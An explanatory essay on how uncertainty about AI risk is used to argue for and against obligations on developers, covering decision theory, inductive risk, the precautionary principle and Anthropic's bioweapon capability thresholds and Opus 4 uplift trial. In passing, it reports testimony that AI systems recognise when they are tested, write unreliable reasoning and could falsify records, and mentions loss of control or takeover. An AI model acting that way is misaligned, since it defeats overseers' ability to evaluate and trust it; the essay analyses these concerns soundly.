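# How AI developers, critics and governments use uncertainty about AI risk to argue for and against obligations

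## What it means to use uncertainty as an argument

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many people inside and outside those companies think that future models could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, but nobody can yet measure well how likely such a catastrophe is. Governments and companies still have to decide what obligations developers should have, meaning what developers must do or refrain from doing under the law or their own published promises. People on every side of the dispute over these obligations use the uncertainty itself as an argument.

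In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company already thought AI might one day produce biological weapons or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity. But it did not know exactly what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how they would play out in practice. He feared that laws written without this knowledge would create pointless compliance work and miss the real dangers. So Anthropic asked only for transparency, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

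The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) starts from similar uncertainty in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He imagines a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. By then Amodei wanted to slow AI development, which Häggström had likened to slowing to 50 km/h, but Häggström's advice was "You need to stop the car!"

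The two men are talking about different years, and Amodei has since come to support binding rules. But both accept that a serious danger lies ahead and that nobody can say exactly where. From this, Amodei argues for a disclosure rule and the other man for a halt, so their conclusions must rest on something besides uncertainty.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty.

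Parts of AI safety are risk in Knight's sense. A developer can put ten thousand harmful requests to a model, count how often the model complies, and expect roughly the same rate from another batch drawn from the same pool. (An attacker need not draw from that pool, which is where the measurement stops helping.)

Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who left OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, guesses in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He has no earlier automations of AI research to count. Knight wrote that people who have only an opinion will express it as a number of successes in a number of trials, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. Such a percentage expresses the speaker's confidence, so two careful people can give very different ones without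 either having miscounted anything.

Knight also thought the distinction mattered less in practice than it seemed. Someone who faces a single isolated case has to act on some opinion of the odds, whether or not they can be measured. The only truly isolated case he could imagine was a decision with one's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction would be a stake of that kind, so people who call the danger unmeasurable still have to judge how likely it is.

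Deep uncertainty is a broader condition. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study by the RAND research institute on planning decades ahead, defined it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Under this definition, a situation can be deeply uncertain even when every party feels quite sure of its own view, as long as the parties disagree on one of these points.

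AI policy meets every part of the definition. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of advanced AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared and could not quantify the worst case (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*).

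People in the field also don't share a model of where the danger comes from. Kokotajlo told the council that AI safety resembles psychology more than engineering, because developers train or grow their systems rather than really designing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, an estimate of "one in three" is incomplete without the choices it assumes. Coxon concedes that the risk depends on such choices by saying "on the current path".

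Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because, he said, the country would lose its edge to China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Coxon weighs extinction against that loss. Better forecasts alone would not resolve their disagreement, because they also value the outcomes differently.

### The four parts of an argument from uncertainty

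Uncertainty alone does not show that developers must do something, or that it is too early to require it. The argument also has to state exactly what is unknown and set a default for what happens while the question stays open, such as whether the developer may release the model. It has to assign the burden of proof, which is the job of producing the evidence that would change the default. Finally, it has to identify evidence that would settle the question, or at least give an idea of what that evidence would look like.

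The same uncertainty can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose nobody can say whether a new model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer can release it under a rule that allows release unless someone shows the model is dangerous, but must wait under a rule that requires the developer to show it is safe first. Even the mild conclusion that someone should run more tests leaves open who pays for them, what result would count, and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. A formula that weighs possible harm against the losses from delay can help settle some of these questions, but it needs probabilities and values, and under deep uncertainty the parties have not agreed on either.

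The positions described so far, and Kokotajlo's request to the Senate, have the following parts. "Implied" marks a part that the speaker leaves the listener to infer.

| Position | What is unknown | Default meanwhile | Burden of proof | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on 2023–24 | The form of the risks and how to test for them | Release continues, with disclosure | On those who want binding rules (implied) | Evidence from disclosures that gives the risks a definite shape |
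| Kokotajlo in 2026 | Whether AI systems that seem to follow their developers' aims really do | Companies put far less computing power into automating AI research | On developers (implied) | Soon almost nothing that a behavioural test could show |
| Häggström in 2026 | Where the precipice is | A full stop | On whoever wants to drive on (implied) | Left open in the metaphor |

There is reason to doubt the last column. Kokotajlo has three reasons for his bleak entry: AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to falsify the record. If he is right, a rule to wait for evidence of danger may mean waiting forever, and a rule to wait for evidence of safety is a ban with no end date. Either rule could still be defensible, but its supporters would have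 to justify it as a permanent arrangement, which people are much less likely to accept than a pause for study.

The burden of proof can shift within a single proposal. Amodei now says that the risks have arrived, citing what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview revealed about cybersecurity, and he wants regulation modelled on the rules for aircraft. In one passage, he says regulators should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. In his list of specific measures, the government may block a model if it determines, based on outside testing, that the model presents unacceptable risks. The two wordings agree when the tests give a clear answer. If the tests are inconclusive, a plain reading of the aircraft comparison would keep the model off the market, even though the listed measure, read the same way, would allow its release.

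A default stays in force even when nobody argues for it. In September 2026 Johnson said of the AI companies that "they can self-police", and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Both men claimed to know, so neither was arguing from uncertainty. Yet Roll Call found no AI safety bill with a critical mass of support, and while Congress passes nothing, developers face the same federal duties as they would if someone had argued successfully for waiting. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, on what it takes for Congress to act: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Taken literally, this means that only an accident would meet the burden of proof for new obligations.

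### When an appeal to uncertainty is strategic

Since the same ignorance is compatible with opposite conclusions, a speaker can choose the default that suits him and cite the ignorance as his reason. Strategic invocation of uncertainty means citing uncertainty in a way that, over time and across questions, changes with the speaker's interests rather than with the evidence. Each statement may still be true, as when someone with a financial interest says that nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be.

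Someone who argues from uncertainty may also be sincere. A 2018 profile in Scientia of Robert Lempert, the lead author of the RAND study, links deep uncertainty to political gridlock because people in a diverse society embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer. When evidence is too thin to settle a question, people's preferences can shape what they sincerely believe.

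Amodei's case shows how hard the judgement can be. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Vice President JD Vance went further and said that AI companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His charge was thin, because he named no company and did not explain what any of them hoped to gain (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026).

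Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledged that there were many ways his concerns could turn out to be moot. A company that wanted no rules could have used that admission to argue against them for years. Amodei instead went on to ask for mandatory testing and gave new evidence as the reason, as someone who sincerely appeals to uncertainty should. But Anthropic's commercial position was also improving, so his change of mind fits Karpf's suspicion about as well as it fits his own account.

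Critics of the companies also have an interest in getting attention and funding, and in seeing their own predictions hold up. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the period in which people could follow an AI's thinking by reading its written reasoning seemed to be ending, "as I predicted it would". He may well be right, but forecasters more easily notice evidence that supports their predictions.

Officials can do the same. Vance acknowledged that AI had both risks and benefits and said he wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. That commits the administration to nothing, which is convenient shortly before midterm elections, but it may also be exactly what he thinks. Only conduct over time, not the wording, can show whether he holds this view or merely finds it convenient.

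### What the documents bind anyone to do

An appeal to uncertainty has greater consequences for its author in some documents than in others. A comment letter, in which a company or campaign group gives a legislature or agency its view of a proposed rule, binds nobody, including its author. Testimony is only slightly more binding. Kokotajlo and Turner appeared before the New York council under subpoena, a rare step for that body, while Coxon came voluntarily. A subpoena can compel a witness to appear and answer questions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the answers. Witnesses who knowingly lie under oath risk prosecution, though it is hard to see how a prosecutor would prove that someone lied about a probability nobody can measure.

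A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The evaluation group METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the earliest from September 2023. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework at the time, for example, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

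An if-then commitment attaches a consequence to a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, which is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. For example, if a model could advise a terrorist through a chemical or biological attack, its developer may release it only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. People can agree to the same commitment whether they expect the capability next year or never, but they can still disagree about whether a model has it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, lists conditions that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive,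 notes that models have now met or nearly met them, and concludes that companies should pause.

These frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it, though each developer still sets its own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements for a framework's content, but it applies only to companies that sign it. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

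Statutes apply whether or not a developer agrees with them. Amodei names New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the California law as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. A head of government's signature does not by itself create that kind of duty. In late September 2026 President Trump signed an agreement that sets out steps for AI companies, but Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reported that the steps are voluntary and largely leave the companies to police themselves.

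## When uncertainty favours acting and when it favours waiting

Someone has to judge whether an obligation, in a statute or a company's own framework, is worth the burden before anyone knows how large the danger is. Some simple mathematics helps with this judgement and shows that uncertainty sometimes favours acting and sometimes waiting, depending on facts that people who cite uncertainty often leave out.

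### The break-even rule

Suppose a disaster would cost L and has a probability p of happening. A duty that costs C would cut that probability by a fraction r. On average the duty prevents a loss of r × p × L, so it pays for itself if that amount is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C / (rL)

If a testing duty costs $1 billion and removes a fifth of the risk (r = 0.2) of a $1 trillion disaster (L), then rL is $200 billion and the break-even probability is 0.5%. A legislator who puts the chance of disaster at 1% should vote for the duty, and one who puts it at 0.2% should vote against it. Neither needs a precise estimate, only a judgment about whether the probability is above or below 0.5%.

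Suppose honest estimates of the chance run from 0.1% to 5%. The duty costs $1 billion and prevents an expected loss of $200 million at the low end or $10 billion at the high end. The formula doesn't determine which estimate to use, so the existing rule stays in place. If developers may currently release models without the tests, supporters of the duty have to persuade people that the chance is above 0.5%, and they can't. If the duty is already in force, its opponents have to show that the chance is below 0.5%, which they can't do either.

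One way out is to average the estimates. Someone who gives 0.1% and 5% equal weight gets 2.55%, well above break-even. In fact it is enough to give the 5% estimate a weight of a little over 8%, because a high estimate pulls an average up much further than a low one pulls it down. This is a real argument for acting, but it depends on who gets to supply and weight the estimates, since anyone can move the average by adding an extreme one. (Minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, needs no weights at all.)

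The other quantities are just as open to dispute. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.005%, and anyone who puts a high enough price on human extinction can justify almost any duty that reduces the risk. Supporters therefore need to show how much the duty would reduce the risk, as well as how bad the disaster would be. If the testing duty removed 0.2% of the danger instead of 20%, the break-even probability for the $1 trillion disaster would be 50%. If the duty made things worse, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead, r would be negative and a larger L would strengthen the case against it.

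### How much evidence is enough

The people who produce the estimates face a similar problem. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they detonated it, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

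Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The threshold for acting depends on how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, in which an evaluator calls a safe model dangerous, and M the harm from a miss, in which the evaluator calls a dangerous model safe. Raising the alarm has the lower expected harm when the probability of danger is above F / (F + M). If a miss would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 1%, and if the two would be equally harmful, it is 50%. So two evaluators can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough to act on. Someone who demands proof of danger before any safeguards is treating false alarms as the worse error, while a developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger is treating misses as worse.

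Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used animal studies of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, to show that these choices arise even in setting a standard of statistical significance. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. False positives tend to lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, and false negatives to underregulation, which harms public health. Researchers can reduce both errors at once only by improving the study, for example by using more animals, and a two-year cancer study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

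Pathologists faced the same trade-off when they counted liver tumours in rats to assess the risk from dioxin. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will make dioxin look worse than it is. Pathologists evaluated one set of slides, from a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, three times and got different tumour counts. In the 1990 evaluation, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation afterwards.

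AI evaluators can face the same kind of borderline case. Suppose a model gives nearly correct instructions for growing a pathogen, with one mistake that an expert would notice and a novice would not. An evaluator can count this as a dangerous success or a harmless failure. If enough answers are like this, the scoring rule determines whether the model crosses a capability threshold.

One objection is that scientists should report the probabilities and let politicians decide what to do about them. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. This doesn't seem to follow, since the scientist could report a range instead. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. Douglas's more practical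 answer is that decision-makers never see many of the choices scientists make. For example, a legislator who reads that a model passed its tests doesn't know how the evaluators scored borderline answers unless they publish that too.

Douglas does not think that values count as evidence. The expense of a ban may be a reason to ask for more evidence before banning dioxin, but it is not a reason to believe that dioxin is harmless. Similarly, a company may openly argue that false alarms do harm and that new duties should therefore require strong evidence, but it can't use that harm to show that its model is safe.

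### What a clean test record shows

Developers often have a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%. A failure rate above 1% would produce at least one failure in 300 trials more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication.

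A 1% upper bound on a model's failure rate gives an AI developer less assurance than it seems to, because a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests will almost certainly comply at least once in a thousand such requests. The developer would need about 600 million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of even one failure in a million requests is below 0.5%.

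Even that many tests would not bound the chance of a catastrophe. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, explains that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent trials. Attackers also keep changing their requests until one works, rather than picking them at random. If models can recognise tests, as Kokotajlo warned the Senate, their failure rate in use may differ from their rate in the laboratory.

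A catastrophe is also a different event from a failed trial. It might require a failure of the model, a person able to exploit that failure and a breakdown of other defences, and 300 test requests measure at most the first of these. It might also be a single event with nothing comparable before it. If we count years instead of test requests, the exact version of the calculation gives an upper bound on the risk of about 53% per year after four years without an AI catastrophe. This bound assumes that the risk is the same each year, although the models keep changing.

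Douglas describes a similar mistake in the dioxin debate. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, and some people took this as evidence of a safe threshold. But each group had only 50 rats, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer, so the threshold may have appeared only because the study was small. An AI safety test with a few dozen participants is likewise too small if the danger is that one malicious user in a thousand gets crucial help.

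People who want more safeguards can misuse clean records too. An upper bound of 1% means the data do not rule out a rate of 1%, but the best estimate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire once the numbers go into a further decision: "It is better to be candid than conservative". According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such bounds exaggerates the risk further. If an attack needs three steps and an analyst multiplies the upper bounds for each, the result is much more pessimistic than a 95% bound on the whole attack. Someone who used that result to compare two policies could easily choose the more dangerous one.

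### When a wider spread raises expected harm

So far, uncertainty has only made it harder to tell whether the true value is above or below a threshold. Under certain conditions, it also raises the harm people should expect, even if their best guess stays the same.

Let x be the size of a problem, and suppose the damage is D(x) = x², so that doubling the problem quadruples the damage. If x is certain to be 2, the damage is 4. If x has an even chance of being 1 or 3, its average is still 2, but the expected damage is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, because the worse outcome adds 5 to the damage while the better one removes only 3. A curve that gets steeper as it rises, like this one, is convex. Jensen's inequality is the general result for such curves, and for x² the extra expected damage equals the variance of x, which here is 1.

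Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, used this result against people who cite uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions. They simulated climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and held its average at about 3°C while increasing the spread. Damage was again equal to the square of the warming. When the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2.5, average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83 in arbitrary units. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%.

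Greater uncertainty also raised the chance of warming below 2°C, to 42.5%. But the damage avoided in the mild cases was smaller than the extra damage in the severe ones, so Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that any appeal to uncertainty is a reason for more concern about unchecked warming.

Climate economists broadly agree that damage accelerates with warming, but there is no agreed damage curve for AI. It is not even clear what x should be. If x is the number of people who can make a biological weapon, damage might accelerate at first, as attacks overwhelm hospitals, and then level off.

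A ceiling on the damage can reverse the result. Suppose the damage is still x² but can never exceed 4, because by then everything is lost. If x is certain to be 2, the damage is still 4, but if x is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the expected damage is now (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. Extinction is such a ceiling, so someone who already thinks disaster is nearly certain should expect less damage as their uncertainty grows.

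The argument is also about the size of the harm, whereas much of the dispute over AI is about its probability. In the break-even rule, the expected loss is proportional to the probability of harm, p, so a wider range of estimates with the same average doesn't change it. Lewandowsky and colleagues also consider disagreement among experts. They show that if the experts' average estimate of the chance of passing a temperature limit stays fixed, greater disagreement makes it more likely that the true risk is very high. But it also makes it more likely that the true risk is very low, and the overall chance of passing the limit stays the same. For AI, this means that a wide range of estimates is no reason for alarm unless it also raises the average, as it did with the estimates of 0.1% and 5%.

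Benefits can be convex as well. Suppose the benefit from a new model is x², where x is now the model's capability. The same even chance of 1 or 3, rather than a certain 2, raises the expected benefit from 4 to 5, so uncertainty becomes a reason to build the model. This is plausible if a slightly better research system makes many more discoveries possible. If both benefits and harms accelerate, a wider spread adds more to whichever accelerates faster. Anyone who uses the convexity argument for or against an obligation therefore has to consider both curves.

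### The value of waiting to learn

Benefits also become convex when people can drop a project that turns out badly, because they keep the good outcomes and cut off the bad ones. Economists have studied this flexibility since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). In the standard case, someone wants to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is permanent, but people may later learn that the untouched land is worth more than they thought. A planner who ignores this possibility undervalues preservation, and economists call the amount left out option value, or quasi-option value. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains that this value comes entirely from being able to use the new information, so it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

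In a simple example with two periods, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't take them back. The model is equally likely to be harmless, in which case publishing the weights is worth $10 billion to society, or dangerous, in which case publishing them costs society $8 billion. Publishing now is worth $1 billion on average, so a simple cost-benefit test favours it.

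Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, and research during that time shows whether the model is harmless. If it is, the developer publishes it, but the delay has reduced the benefit from $10 billion to $8 billion. If it is harmful, the developer doesn't publish it. The average benefit is half of $8 billion, or $4 billion, which is $3 billion better than publishing immediately. Waiting would remain better unless the delay cost more than $8 billion of the original $10 billion.

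This depends on two assumptions, and the table shows what happens when each one fails. In the last row, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own servers, so it can withdraw a dangerous model after $1 billion of damage.

| Situation | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release is permanent and the year settles the question | $1 billion | $4 billion |
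| Release is permanent and the year teaches nothing | $1 billion | $0 |
| The developer can withdraw the model and the year settles the question | $4.5 billion | $4 billion |

The value of waiting depends on whether a mistake would be hard to undo and whether the delay will produce information. Calls to pause AI development until the science improves and calls to delay regulation until there is more evidence are both weak if nobody plans to do the research.

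The call to wait can also appeal to option value, because regulation can be irreversible too. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Money spent on complying with a rule may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting, but damage may also be permanent, which favours acting early.

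Pindyck gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and ends a flow of pollution. Each ton now causes $20 of harm a year, and in ten years society will learn whether that figure has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, which are equally likely. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, society should adopt the policy now, because the benefits come to $2.5 billion. But if society waits and adopts the policy only if the harm has risen, it saves an expected $1.330 billion in costs and suffers an expected $1.243 billion in extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million.

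That result is easily reversed. If the pollution disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if society could recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it. In this example, repeal makes sense only if it would recover more than 62.5% of the cost. A sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it, is therefore a small concession if developers will already have spent the money by the time the law lapses.

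Greater uncertainty favours waiting in Pindyck's example. Widening the possible future harm to either nothing or $40 per ton leaves the average unchanged but raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. This is compatible with Lewandowsky and colleagues' result, because the two analyses answer different questions under different assumptions. Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated the damage if emissions continue, assuming that damage accelerates. Pindyck asked when to adopt a policy, and in this example damage rises in proportion to pollution. Making the bad outcome worse doesn't affect his calculation, because in that case society adopts the policy in year ten anyway. The advantage of waiting grows only because society would have more regret about having paid for the policy if the harm turned out to be mild.

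For AI, the weak point is the assumption that society will still be able to act in year ten. Pollution builds up gradually, but an AI system that escaped human control might leave society no later chance to act. Fisher and Hanemann studied a closer case, a lake that may suffer permanent damage if nobody controls the pollution in time. If the authorities act and then learn that the lake was in no danger, they can lift the controls, but they can't undo the damage if they wait and the lake passes its threshold. The prospect of learning more can therefore strengthen the case for acting early.

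People who oppose AI regulation can answer that a halt would also be hard to undo, because research teams would break up and competitors abroad would take the lead. That may well be true of a long halt, but it is much less true of a duty to disclose test results, which costs little, is easy to repeal and produces some of the information that everyone says they are waiting for. The economic models leave out this gain in information. Fisher and Hanemann, for instance, assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the authorities decide.

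### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties deal with uncertainty through the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should take care to avoid a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, separates weak versions from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad argument for delay, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or what should happen in the meantime.

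In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists issued the Wingspread Declaration, a strong version of the precautionary principle. The declaration calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It covers threats of any size, while the Rio Declaration covers only serious or irreversible ones.

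Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from unsafe drugs but also keeps useful drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The expense of regulation can also lead to deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy, although economists disagree about the size of this effect and how it works.

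One of his examples was the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to over 100 lives a year. By the most pessimistic estimate he cites, spending $200 million could itself cause as many as 30 deaths. A regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could therefore neither tighten the limit nor leave it unchanged.

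Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice because people notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to trust nature more than new technology. Some also have an interest in ignoring the other risks. For example, he accuses European farmers of invoking precaution to hold back American competitors who rely more on genetically modified crops.

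Defenders of the principle reply that officials neglect distant dangers and are too optimistic about small ones, so a rule that leans towards caution corrects an existing bias. Sunstein accepts that this is sometimes true, but says officials may also neglect the people who would gain from a new technology, such as poor people who would benefit from cheaper food. The defenders' argument seems stronger for AI than for most technologies, since developers can afford to lobby and the possible victims of a future accident don't know who they are. But patients whose future treatment might depend on AI research don't know who they are either.

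A blunter reply is that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post by an advocacy group, gives the example of offshore oil drilling. If saving energy would make some wells unnecessary, the choice is between a possible catastrophe and no appreciable risk. Sunstein's objection has little force in such cases, but identifying them requires comparing the risks, which is what Sunstein wanted.

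Other defenders read the principle as something other than a rule for choosing actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) distinguishes a procedural reading, which sets conditions on how people should choose policies, from an epistemic one, which concerns what they should infer and believe. A procedural version for AI might require a developer to publish its evidence and answer outside critics before release. The principle would then not forbid every option, but it would no longer settle whether the release should go ahead.

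Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that doing nothing about emissions is an active decision to keep adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. By the same reasoning, a government that waits before regulating AI should have to defend its choice. But a government that halts development has also made a choice with consequences. Häggström's advice to stop the car in the fog is easy to accept because a parked car is safe. House Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium is, in effect, that China would keep developing AI. If he is right, stopping also carries a serious risk, and precaution alone doesn't determine which risk to take.

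## Adding safeguards because a danger cannot be ruled out

AI developers have written a narrower kind of precaution into their frontier safety frameworks. Under a rule-out standard, a developer adds the safeguards for a dangerous ability unless it can show that its model lacks that ability. Under a rule-in standard, it adds them only once someone has shown that the model has it. The choice of standard matters only when it is unclear whether a model has the ability, which has been true of several of the most capable models since 2025.

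### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy starts from capability thresholds. The one that mattered most in 2025 was CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Evaluators then test the model. In the system card, a report released with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out evaluation is a task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, so a model that fails it probably lacks the ability. A rule-in evaluation is harder, often involves a trial with human participants, and gives positive evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations, which are cheaper to run, but a model that passes them may still lack the dangerous ability.

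A model that falls just short of a danger threshold may still be dangerous, because users find better ways to work with it after testing. Developers therefore want a safety buffer between the model and the threshold. Anthropic requires stronger protections if a model has reached a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. It has never been clear how far is sufficient. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence and had used observation and rough predictions instead.

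At Anthropic, the testing teams write a report and another internal team criticises it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the model may have reached CBRN-3, a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If they cannot rule that out, the company applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which makes the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

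On one of Anthropic's virology tests, a score below 50% rules the danger out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Until there is more evidence, a model that scores 65% gets the safeguards under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard.

### Claude Opus 4 and a trial with room for doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. Its main evidence included a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 63% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less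 capable model that Anthropic released at the same time.

Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 produced an improvement of 2.53 times, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered this too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That caution seems reasonable, because Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both averages, and at the extremes of those margins the improvement could have been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times.

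A rule-in standard based on the same trial would have been nearly useless. Since the control group scored 25%, a perfect score with the model would have been an improvement of only four times, so no model could have reached the mark of five. (Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too.)

The other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83%, just above the rule-in threshold, and 72%, in the middle zone. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The threshold for concern was 27, and an older Claude model had beaten them on 18. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Anthropic did not know how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how a better score on a written plan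 translates into real-world help.

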